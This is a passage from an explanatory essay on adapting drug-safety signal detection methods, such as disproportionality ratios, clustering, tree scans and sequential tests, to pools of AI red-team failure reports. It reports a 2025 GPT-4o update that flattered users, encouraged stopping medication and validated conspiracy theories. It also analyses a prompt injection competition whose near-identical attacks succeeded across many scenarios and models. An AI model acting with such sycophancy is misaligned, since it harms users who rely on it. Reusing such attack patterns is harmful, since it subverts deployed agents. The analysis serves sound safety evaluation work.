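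Analysts can start their search for the model that is masking a failure type in others with the one that has the most reports of it. In a companion paper, *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality* (2014), Maignen and colleagues show that for any side effect, the drug with the most reports of it has the strongest masking effect. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) describes an algorithm that automatically identifies influential outliers and runs a parallel analysis without them.

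In a small pool, a program can recalculate each PRR several times, leaving out a different comparison model each time. If model A's PRR rises from 0.28 to 4 when one model is left out, that model was masking the excess. The method fails if two models each have 900 such reports, because leaving out one still leaves the other. Comparing model A's share with the median of the other models' shares avoids this problem. If the eight ordinary models have similar shares, the median stays near 0.75% and the ratio near 4, whether one or two models are flooded.

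Removing the largest source of masking doesn't always eliminate it. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis, a FAERS pharmacovigilance study* used 34 drugs with no expected link to osteonecrosis (bone death) as negative controls. Their RORs should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. It rose to 0.38 after the researchers removed reports about two groups of drugs that accounted for 58% of cases, and to 0.44 after they also removed reports about steroids. Red team analysts could use models that testers have already found to be ordinary in some respect as negative controls. If all of these have ratios far below 1, there is still masking in the pool.

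Analysts should remove the publicised model only from the comparisons it distorts, and publish the results with and without it. They should also choose the removal rule before seeing the results, because someone who can drop any comparison model can produce almost any ratio.

### Confounding by test scenario

Models can also appear to differ because people tested them in different scenarios. Suppose a failure type makes up 10% of reports in scenario X and 1% in scenario Y, whichever model is tested. Scenario X accounts for 80% of model A's reports but only 20% of the other models' reports.

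| | Model A | Other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario X | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Scenario Y | 2 of 200 (1%) | 72 of 7,200 (1%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 252 of 9,000 (2.8%) | 2.9 |

Model A is no different from the other models in either scenario, but combining the scenarios makes it look nearly three times as bad. The scenario confounds the comparison because it affects both the failure type and how often each model appears in the data.

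Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues found the same pattern with insulin and strokes. VigiBase held 167 reports that listed both, compared with 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of a stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 listed both, compared with 166 expected, so the excess disappeared.

Confounding can also hide a difference. Finasteride, a drug that mostly men take, had 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, which was not a signal. Among men, there were 47 reports, but only 1 was expected because breast cancer is rare in them. A model that red teamers tested mainly in easy scenarios could likewise look ordinary in the whole pool, even if it failed more often than other models in those scenarios.

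Analysts can correct for this by comparing reports within the same scenario. In stratification, they calculate an expected count for each scenario and add these up. For model A this gives 800 × 10% + 200 × 1% = 82, which matches the number observed. In subgrouping, they keep a separate result for each scenario. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research consortium, found that subgrouping drug reports by age and country performed better than stratification.

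Subgrouping can reveal a weakness limited to one setting. The antibiotic ceftriaxone had fewer reports of hepatitis than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than expected among patients over 85 (31 against 13). In a red team pool, analysts could miss a failure that occurs only in Hausa among thousands of English reports unless they examine each language separately.

Subgrouping, however, soon leaves too few reports in each subgroup to show a signal. Suppose a model has 12 reports of a failure type against 4 expected. The lower limit of its IC is 0.50, which is a signal. If the reports divide evenly among four scenarios, each has 3 against 1 expected and a lower limit of −0.85, so none is a signal. A stratified analysis would still compare 12 reports with 4 expected. For sparse failure types, analysts should therefore use the stratified result to look for an overall excess and the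 scenario results as clues to its source.

Restricting the comparison can also make masking worse. The leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel had 70 reports of anaemia against 23 expected. Among reports that listed leukaemia as the reason for treatment, Fusaroli and colleagues found 33 against 36 expected. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, which could explain the change. But other drugs with many anaemia reports also made up a much larger share of the restricted comparison group, which could have hidden a real effect.

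Dividing reports by something that the failure itself affects can also hide a real pattern. The cancer drug pembrolizumab, which can damage the heart, had 359 reports of heart failure when 152 were expected. Among serious reports only, the excess disappeared, with 261 reports when 291 were expected. Heart failure makes a report serious, but so does the cancer, so counting only serious reports kept an unusually large share of pembrolizumab's reports about milder reactions. Red team analysts should group reports by things settled before the attempt, such as scenario, language, access route and contest wave, rather than by how harmful the judges considered the result.

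### Thousands of comparisons at once

Each additional grouping increases the number of signals that can arise by chance. The earlier example of 13 models and 100 failure types had 1,300 comparisons. Splitting each comparison by 41 scenarios makes 53,300, and a 2.5% error rate would then produce up to about 1,330 false signals. The actual number would be much lower because most of the cells would be nearly empty, but it could still exceed the number of real differences.

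The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict with so many tests. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false signals among those flagged. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with:

q × i / m

Here m is the number of comparisons and q is the acceptable share of false signals. The analyst finds the last p-value in the list that is below its limit and flags that pair and every pair before it. With 1,300 comparisons and q = 5%, the limit is 0.000038 for the smallest p-value, the same as under Bonferroni, but 0.00038 for the tenth. If ten pairs pass, on average about 0.5 of them should be due to chance.

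Researchers often neglect to correct for multiple tests. In *Pharmacovigilance studies without a priori hypothesis*, Gaucher, Sabatier and colleagues (2023) reviewed 92 drug safety studies that searched for associations without a hypothesis, and found no common correction procedure. Analyses that use the IC still need a correction, because its shrinkage reduces false alarms but does not limit how many of the flagged pairs are false.

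Corrections for chance don't remove systematic errors. Model A's false excess in the scenario example has a chi-squared value of 81, which would remain significant under any of these procedures. In VigiBase, the cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. About 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, probably because they came from one lawsuit. After Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues removed every report with that combination, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

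A very large ratio can be a sign of an error in the data. Lanadelumab had 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, against 0.6 expected, but the drug is a treatment for that disease. A red team pool could contain the same mistake if coders entered a scenario's goal as the failure type even when the attack had failed.

### How well the statistics find known side effects

Researchers test detection rules on a reference set of known side effects. They measure sensitivity, the share of those effects that a rule flags, and precision, the share of the rule's flags that are in the set. Suppose testers have confirmed 40 weaknesses in an old red team pool. A loose rule that flags 60 patterns, 30 of them confirmed, has a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 50%. A strict rule that flags 25, 20 of them confirmed, has a sensitivity of 50% and a precision of 80%.

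PROTECT tested 15 rules on 220 products in seven drug safety databases. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains that performance varied widely between databases and that rules with higher sensitivity often had lower precision. No rule was consistently best. A threshold that works well in VigiBase could therefore do badly in a red team pool.

Precision also fell as products got older. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* gives several likely reasons, including more varied patients, publicity and the accumulation of unrelated reports. Rules applied to a red team pool that covers several years could lose precision in the same way, so organisers should re-test them as the pool grows.

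These methods can still work well with enough reports. A version of DuMouchel's method that aimed to keep false discoveries to 5% found 87% of the reference signals with more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before a drug safety committee investigated them. That figure leaves out the rarest events, which are the hardest to detect early.

Some real side effects never produce a statistical signal. VigiBase has 31 reports of light sensitivity with the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four of them the reaction went away when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient took it again. Testers can get the same kind of evidence about a model by re-running the prompt.

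An organiser building a reference set for red teaming should include weaknesses that most models share. If the set contains only differences between models, a disproportionality rule could score 100% for sensitivity while missing the most widespread failures. Organisers without a reference set can start with a few controls. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, used side effects already on the drugs' labels to check that its method could find known problems. Its negative controls were four common complaints, such as headache and nausea, for which the drugs were not expected to interact.

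### A flood of weak papers and the READUS-PV guideline

Disproportionality is so easy to calculate from public data that some journals now restrict studies that rely on it. The number of studies searching FAERS for signals rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of them in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers that year. In July 2025, the journal stopped considering such studies unless its editors had invited them. The publisher Frontiers began to require independent validation, and its pharmacology journal rejected 739 FAERS submissions in just over a year.

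The growth seems to have continued. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) summarises an analysis of publications that used nine health datasets, including FAERS. In 2025 there were about 11,577 more of these publications than expected from earlier trends. Formulaic titles suggest that AI tools wrote many of them, though the analysis can't establish this for individual papers.

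Some of the mistakes are basic. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, told Retraction Watch about a paper that linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a condition doctors prescribe it to treat. But he estimated that 60% to 70% of post-approval changes to drug labels come from databases like FAERS, so the data are useful when analyzed competently.

The READUS-PV guideline sets out what a published disproportionality study should report. In *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) describe how 34 experts agreed on 32 recommendations for the main text and 12 for the abstract. They cite earlier findings that over 75% of published studies omitted details needed to understand or repeat the analysis, and that more than two thirds of authors overstated or misread their results.

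The guideline transfers easily to red teaming. The table adapts some of its main items.

| READUS-PV asks for | Counterpart in a red team publication |
|---|---|
| Database, extraction date and exclusions | Exercises, model versions, dates and number of reports removed as duplicates |
| Reason for the study and any hypothesis set in advance | Whether analysts chose the question before seeing the counts, and how many comparisons they made |
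| How researchers grouped drugs and events | Version of the failure type list, and which model versions count as one model |
| Statistic, threshold and sensitivity analyses | The same, with results by scenario and without any dominant model or red teamer |
| Review of individual cases | Number of transcripts read and prompts re-run, with the results |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | Who paid for the exercise, and whether they develop any of the models |

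READUS-PV covers how researchers describe a study, not whether they designed it well, so completing the checklist doesn't guarantee a sound result. Its developers planned to measure whether it improves published studies, and they acknowledge that compliance with similar guidelines is often poor, even in journals that endorse them.

*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024), an overview by the same group, warns against using disproportionality alone to compare the safety of drugs, and the same caution applies to AI models. Because these ratios ignore how often a model fails overall, a ranking based on them could put a safe model with one prominent weakness below a model that fails more often in every category. Organisers who want to publish a ranking should use failure rates from the same attacks on every model, with intervals that show which models are too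 close to separate.

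## Clustering reports to find failures that no code describes

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, users complained that ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication, validated conspiracy theories and was annoying. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that the company had not identified the problem beforehand, and noticed it because so many people posted about the same thing. If these complaints had instead gone into a pool with a fixed list of codes, coders could reasonably have filed them under "unsafe medical advice", "misinformation" and "poor answer". Each count might have risen a little, but no code would have described the flattery that the complaints had in common.

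Disproportionality statistics compare counts of codes, so they can only find failures that already have a code. Reading the reports filed under "no suitable code" helps find failures that fit no existing code, but each of the ChatGPT complaints would have fitted one. In clustering, a program groups similar reports before anyone names the failure, and people then work out what the reports in each group share.

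### Grouping side-effect reports by all their terms

A side-effect report often lists several events, and a program can compare whole lists instead of counting one event at a time. A common method, the mixture model, assumes that the reports come from several hidden groups, each with its own probability for every event. Suppose 80% of reports in group X mention headache and 60% mention dizziness, compared with 10% and 20% in group Y. If the two events are independent within each group, a report has a 48% chance of mentioning both in group X and a 2% chance in group Y. The program would therefore assign a report that mentions both to X, unless Y was far larger. The program has to estimate these percentages, so it starts with random guesses, assigns the reports to groups, re-estimates the percentages and repeats until the results barely change.

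Different starting guesses can produce different groups. vigiGroup, a method from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, runs several of these analyses and joins the reports that repeatedly end up together. Norén, Meldau and Chandler (2021), in *Consensus clustering for case series identification and adverse event profiles in pharmacovigilance*, tested it on VigiBase reports about three randomly chosen drugs. They measured stability with the adjusted Rand index, which reflects how well two groupings of the same reports agree on which pairs belong together. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

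vigiGroup scored between 0.80 and 0.92. To give a sense of the scale, suppose one run splits 100 reports into two groups of 50. If a second run swaps two reports from each group, the index is about 0.84, and if it swaps ten from each, the index falls to 0.35. Norén and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out an "intruder", a report that didn't belong with the others from a group. People succeeded 86% to 94% of the time. These are good results, though three drugs are a small test. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Improving signal detection with vigiGroup* lists appendicitis after COVID-19 vaccination among the possible signals that the method has since identified.

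*Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (2017), an earlier cluster analysis of VigiBase, shows more clearly how clustering can help when reports lack a name for the problem. It looked at reports about HPV vaccines after doctors in Denmark and Japan had described girls with chronic fatigue, chronic pain or a racing heart on standing up. The analysis found 54 groups of at least five reports. The four largest held 71% of the reports and described side effects already on the label. Four smaller groups, with a total of 694 reports, centred on headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting. Between 44% and 89% of the reports in each of these groups were serious, compared with 24% of all HPV vaccine reports. Only a minority included a diagnosis that would explain the symptoms, so a search for those diagnoses would have missed most of the reports.

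The combination of symptoms was also more common in reports about HPV vaccines than in reports about other vaccines for females of the same ages. This did not establish that the vaccines caused the symptoms. European regulators had concluded in 2015 that the evidence did not support a causal link with the three suspected conditions.

### Searching every level of a hierarchy

Testing related codes as a group can also find a pattern spread across them. Suppose a red team dictionary has an "invented source" branch with four codes: court cases, journal articles, quotations and statistics. Model A has 6 reports under each code, against 3 expected. The lower limit of the IC is −0.52 for each code, so none is a signal. The whole branch has 24 reports, against 12 expected, and a lower limit of 0.29, so it is a signal.

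Analysts could test every branch this way, but each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. The tree-based scan statistic, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues introduced in 2003, searches all the codes and branches together and corrects for the number of tests. It gives each branch G this score:

LR(G) = c × ln(c / x) + (C − c) × ln[(C − c) / (X − x)]

For red team reports, c is the number of model A's reports under the branch and x is the number for all models. C and X are the corresponding totals for the whole tree. The program considers only branches that make up a larger share of model A's reports than of the whole pool, and finds the one with the highest score. It then generates 9,999 random datasets with no real differences and finds the highest score in each. If the real dataset's highest score ranks 20th among all 10,000, its p-value is 0.002. Every random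 dataset goes through the same search, so a large tree doesn't by itself produce more false alarms.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, compared methods on simulated data with no real associations. When they flagged every PRR whose lower limit exceeded 1, nearly every dataset produced at least one false alarm. The tree-based scan, with a 5% threshold, produced false alarms in about 5% of datasets.

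The same scan, applied to Korean reports about the diabetes drug voglibose, flagged digestive disorders as a group, with 115 reports against 74 expected. The study's rules for the PRR and IC did not flag the group. The scan also separately flagged two disorders within it, indigestion (35 reports against 7 expected) and flatulence (15 against 0.4). Without those two, the group has 65 reports against 66 expected, so there was no general excess of digestive disorders. When a scan flags a branch, analysts should remove any flagged codes beneath it and check whether an excess remains.

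TreeScan is popular, but few studies have used it on voluntary reports. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, found 44 studies that used the method, of which only about seven drew on voluntary reports. Most used insurance claims, health records or vaccination registers. The Sentinel Initiative's *Use of TreeScan by Non-Sentinel Investigators* summarises one of the seven, which tested several methods on Korean reports about pneumococcal vaccines. TreeScan was the most accurate of them, at only 70%.

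One idea on the same list would suit AI models. Researchers built a tree from the manufacturing history of vaccine batches, so that a scan could trace an excess of side effects to a shared ingredient batch. They tested the method only on simulated data. A red team organiser could put a base model at the top of a tree, its fine-tuned versions below and the products that use them at the bottom. An excess of failure reports across one branch would suggest that its products inherited a weakness from a model they share.

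A scan can only test groups that someone has defined in the tree. If the ChatGPT complaints were on three different branches, their common feature would be in the text, and no scan would group them. vigiGroup would also struggle if each report had only one failure type.

### From transcripts to named groups

Dziemian and colleagues applied text clustering to the red team pool from the 2026 prompt injection competition to find out which kinds of attack people had used. This is the largest worked example of text clustering on such a pool, and the five steps they followed would also work for grouping failures.

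Google's Gemini 3 Flash first summarised each submission in up to eight short tags with descriptions, producing over 150,000 tags, or about two per submission. The instruction for writing the summaries largely determines what the groups will be about. To group reports by failure, an organiser could ask for one sentence on what the model did wrong, leaving out names, subject matter and the language of the conversation. The summaries should all be about the same length.

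An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers grouped the vectors with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. This produced nearly 1,000 clusters, averaging about 150 tags each.

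Gemini 3 Flash then named and described each cluster after reading ten randomly chosen tags from it. The larger Gemini 3 Pro reduced the nearly 1,000 descriptions to a short list, which the researchers reviewed by hand to produce the final 27 categories. They then applied these categories to all the attempts. Each attempt received four on average, so several categories often apply to the same attempt even though their definitions are mostly distinct.

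Attempts in the top three categories succeeded 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. These differences are small, and the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. A category may also score well because skilled people chose it more often. The ranking was quite different for office tools, coding and graphical interfaces, so a single ranking would mislead a developer who makes only coding agents.

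All 27 categories describe methods, so they could fill the method field in a red team dictionary. But finding new failure types would require summaries of how the models responded.

### Five families of near-identical attacks

Two attacks in the same category may look nothing alike, so Dziemian and colleagues ran a separate search for successful attacks that differed by only a few words. This time they embedded the attacks themselves, because they were looking for shared wording. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

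similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (5, 0) it is 15/25, or 0.6. The competition's vectors had 768 numbers each. The researchers linked every pair of attacks with a similarity above 0.8, treated each connected set as a family, and kept the families that covered at least three scenarios.

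| Attacks in family | Scenarios | Models | Contributors | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 0.920 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0.845 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.991 |

The largest family matters because nearly the same text worked in about half of the scenarios and on most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models share a weakness, perhaps from the way developers train them to follow instructions.

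This method doesn't require every pair in a family to match, so two quite different attacks can be grouped together if both resemble a third. The three-scenario rule also excludes any family found in only one or two scenarios, however harmful. The rule makes sense in a search for widely usable attacks, but a search for serious failures should omit it.

### Complaints about a medical scribe, and ordinary chats

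Researchers can also cluster complaints from people who were not trying to make a model fail. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed doctors' feedback on software that listens to appointments and drafts medical notes. One set contained 467 written comments from 55 doctors, or about one comment per hundred appointments.

The researchers clustered the comments, removed the clusters that had nothing to do with safety, and clustered the rest again. With the other complaints gone, safety problems could form their own clusters more easily. Both people and GPT-4o labelled the results. Wrong drug names, doses or instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related feedback. One example was a note with too little detail on how to taper a medication. Any safety comment in a discarded cluster would have been lost, so a sample of what the first round removes is worth reading.

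At a minute each, people could have read all 467 comments in about eight hours. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that did this for another scribe, investigating 107 pieces of feedback and sorting them by outcome, such as a fix to the software, a request for a new feature, or a clinician who had misunderstood how the scribe was meant to work. These categories are more useful than clusters because someone had looked into each case. Reading the competition's 67,634 submissions at the same pace would take over 1,100 hours.

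Anthropic's Clio (2024) clustered ordinary conversations of every kind with Claude. According to Dai and colleagues, it runs k-means on a fixed batch of transcripts and then has Claude label the clusters, to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. The scribe study and the competition have since used much the same steps on complaints and attacks. A larger share of that text concerns failures, because people file a report only when they think something has gone wrong.

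### When a cluster is not a failure

A clustering program groups reports that have similar data, but that similarity may have little to do with the cause. *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports* (Ward, Thorsen and colleagues, 2019) sorted 963 Danish reports about HPV vaccines into four clusters. Fatigue, dizziness and headache were the most common symptoms in all four. One of the main differences was the number of terms listed per report, with a median of 42 in one cluster and 20, 16 and 5 in the others. The clusters might therefore reflect how thorough the reports were rather than four different syndromes.

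Clustering also revealed a likely reporting bias. In one cluster of 130 reports, 95% dated from 2015 or later, when Danish media were covering the vaccine heavily, and 45 belonged to a spike in December 2015. Ward and colleagues concluded that publicity had probably stimulated these reports, although new diagnostic criteria may also have contributed.

Clustering may group the transcripts in a red team pool by scenario, language or one person's writing style rather than by failure. Fifty reports about a travel assistant could form one cluster containing ten different failures, while reports of the same failure in Hausa and English end up in separate clusters. Clustering summaries that leave out the setting reduces this problem, but the summarising model may also leave out the important detail.

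Machine-written names can make a mixed cluster look coherent. Suppose a cluster has 150 tags and 15 of them describe something different from the rest. A model that reads ten tags at random has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the 15. Even if it sees one, it has to write a single name, and will probably describe the majority. Someone who reads only the list of names can see that two overlap, but can't tell whether the reports in a cluster fit its name.

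Clustering is most likely to miss small groups of reports. K-means assigns every report to a cluster, so 12 reports of a new and dangerous failure may join a cluster of 200 milder ones. Merging nearly 1,000 clusters into 27 categories, or about 37 clusters per category, can also hide small groups. Mixture models can miss them too, because the number of reports limits how many terms a model can include. A model with m groups and k terms needs at least m × k + m − 1 reports, so Ward and colleagues could include only 192 of the 1,144 terms in their data. Five groups with 192 terms would have needed 964 reports, one more than they had. They acknowledge that they may have missed small clusters with rare symptoms.

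Organisers can partly avoid this by clustering the most harmful reports separately, as the scribe researchers did with safety comments. They can also use a method that leaves unusual reports unassigned, and have someone read those.

### Checking the clusters

The analyst should repeat the clustering with different random starts, numbers of clusters, embedding models and instructions for the summaries. The adjusted Rand index measures how much the whole grouping changes between runs, but how often a cluster's reports stay together is more useful for judging that cluster. A cluster whose reports stay together in nine runs out of ten deserves attention, while one that appears only with 40 clusters and one embedding model probably results from those settings.

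A similarity cut-off needs the same treatment. In the competition, three of the five families had a mean similarity below 0.85, so raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.85 would remove some of their links and might break them up. The other two families, with means of 0.920 and 0.991, would be less affected.

People should also sort a sample of reports without seeing the program's clusters or their names. The organisers could give two reviewers 60 transcripts from six clusters and ask them to group those that a single fix might resolve. If the reviewers agree with each other but not with the program, the program has probably grouped the reports by something other than cause. An intruder test is quicker, but the intruder should come from the same scenario and language as the other reports. Otherwise a reviewer could pick out one travel transcript among four about email by its topic, without considering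 the failures.

To test a cluster's name, the organisers can give a reviewer the name and description along with 25 reports from the cluster and 25 from neighbouring clusters, in random order. If the reviewer thinks only 14 of the cluster's 25 reports fit, the name describes only about half of the cluster. If many of the reports from neighbouring clusters also fit, the name is too broad or the cluster is incomplete.

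Analysts should list how many distinct reporters, models and scenarios each cluster contains, because one person reusing a template can produce a large, tight cluster.

A cluster that passes these checks can become a new code. Someone writes a definition, and coders apply it to the whole pool, including reports that the program put outside the cluster. Analysts can then compare models in the usual way, but they need different reports from the ones that suggested the code. If they searched those reports for unusual groups about model A, a high ratio for model A partly results from the search. They can set aside half the pool before clustering and use it for the comparison, or count only the reports that arrive after they define the code.

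## Testing for a pattern while reports are still arriving

Analysts who count only the reports that arrive after they define a new code have to decide when to check the totals. If they wait six months, the developer may have replaced the model. If they run an ordinary significance test after every report, they will get far more false alarms than the test's stated error rate suggests.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

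A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, report that McPherson, a statistician, calculated the chance to be nearly 20% for ten checks of accumulating data. It would be 40% if each check used a separate dataset, but here each check reuses the data from the earlier ones. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* puts the chance at 26.1% for an experiment tested after every observation. If the checks never end, a false alarm is eventually certain.

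McPherson's remedy was a stricter threshold. With ten checks, requiring a p-value below 1.07% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The analyst has to fix the number of checks in advance, which is easier in a clinical trial than in a pool that stays open indefinitely.

### MaxSPRT and vaccine monitoring

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health organisations, has used rapid repeated checks since 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. For a new meningococcal vaccine, it combined data from eight health plans every week (*Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*). Its main test is MaxSPRT, the maximized sequential probability ratio test. At each check, this compares the number of events so far (O) with the number expected if the vaccine is harmless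 (E):

score = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)

The score is zero if O is no higher than E. Analysts raise an alarm when the score passes a critical value they set before monitoring begins. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) find this value by simulation in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. They generate, for example, a million histories in which the vaccine is harmless, record the highest score in each, and choose the value that only 5% of those scores exceed.

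Suppose E has reached 10. In a single test at the 5% level, 16 events would be significant. If the critical value for repeated testing is 3, 16 events score 1.5 and don't trigger an alarm, while 19 events score 3.2 and do. The three extra events are required because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

In a test on records of about eight million insured people, MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two harmless comparison drugs (*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*). But it depends on a correct expected count. Researchers developing the Datalink's methods found that an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because data collection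 had improved (*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*).

To measure how much such errors matter, Schuemie and colleagues took 93 outcomes that a swine flu vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe, and checked them monthly for nine months against rates from the previous year. Without correction, 28.0% of these outcomes set off a false alarm. MaxSPRT reduced this to 18.3%. It fell to 5.4% only when they also raised the critical value to allow for the typical bias in the other harmless outcomes. When they compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times, the false alarm rate was 4.3% even without a correction. Red team analysts can do something similar by comparing each person's results on different models.

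### Testing a group's share of the reports

MaxSPRT suits health records, which show how many people received a vaccine and what happened to them. The test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* needs only reports and each group's share of the system's users. To find groups that suffer more harm than average, it checks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users, where the analyst chooses β.

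A group can exceed β because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. The two effects multiply:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per real event divided by the average number. If relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk is at least β / b.

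Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, so its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users. If the group files at most 25% more reports per real event than average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4. The 25% limit can't be checked from the reports themselves, since they don't show how many events went unreported.

### Betting against the claim that nothing is wrong

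One version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of users (q). After each report, the money (W) changes as follows:

ln(new W) = ln(old W) + ln[1 + λ × (X − βq)]

X is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The program sets the stake, λ, between 0 and 1 before it reads the report. It raises the stake when recent bets have won and lowers it when they have lost.

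If the group's true share of reports is no more than βq, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of $1 ever growing to $K is at most 1 in K, however long the betting continues. The analyst sounds the alarm when ln(W) reaches:

ln(number of groups / α)

α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm about any group. With 20 groups and α = 5%, the money has to reach $400.

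For a group with 10% of users, a β of 2 and a fixed stake of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports is 40%, the money will reach $400 after about 84 reports. With 200 groups it has to reach $4,000, which takes about 116 reports, so monitoring many groups adds a fairly short delay.

The researchers also tried two versions of a simpler test, the Z-test, which counts each group's reports and compares the total with a rising threshold. The strict version guarantees the false alarm rate for any number of reports. The approximate version has a lower threshold but gives that guarantee only for large numbers of reports, so the researchers kept it from raising an alarm during the first 25 vaccine reports.

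### Replaying the myocarditis reports

COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. To see how soon the tests would have found this pattern, the researchers replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from national figures, and set α to 10%.

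The value of β was set to 2 on the assumption that, in any group, people without myocarditis file mistaken reports at no more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, a group that reports at more than twice the average rate must include some real cases. All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
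| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

Part of the delay for boys is because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

How quickly a test flags a group depends partly on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the approximate Z-test had flagged a group by the 100th report in every ordering, the betting test in about 80 orderings and the strict Z-test in about 20.

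The researchers also ran the replay already knowing that myocarditis was the reaction to examine. They suggest that doctors' case reports in early 2021 could have prompted the choice. A regulator without that clue might have monitored 1,000 reactions in the same 29 groups. The alarm level would then rise from ln(290), or 5.7, to ln(290,000), or 12.6. If the evidence built up steadily, the betting test would need roughly 135 myocarditis reports instead of 61. VAERS had that many by late April, so the test would be slower but still useful.

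The alarm also doesn't prove that the vaccine was responsible. Myocarditis from other causes is more common in young men too, so they could be over-represented even if the vaccine had no effect.

### Mortgage refusals and misleading reports

A second experiment tested what happens when many reports do not describe the harm of interest. It used 2019 records from three of the largest US mortgage lenders and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No applicants had filed reports, so the researchers simulated three reporting patterns among those whose applications had failed.

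The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings. "Highest relative reporting" is the smallest b that would have been true for every group.

| Who reports | Highest relative reporting | Reports before alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
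| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups with a clearly raised risk under all three patterns. The least relevant reports set off the alarm soonest, so a quick alarm does not mean the evidence is good. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and re-running the test at higher values, which is statistically valid.

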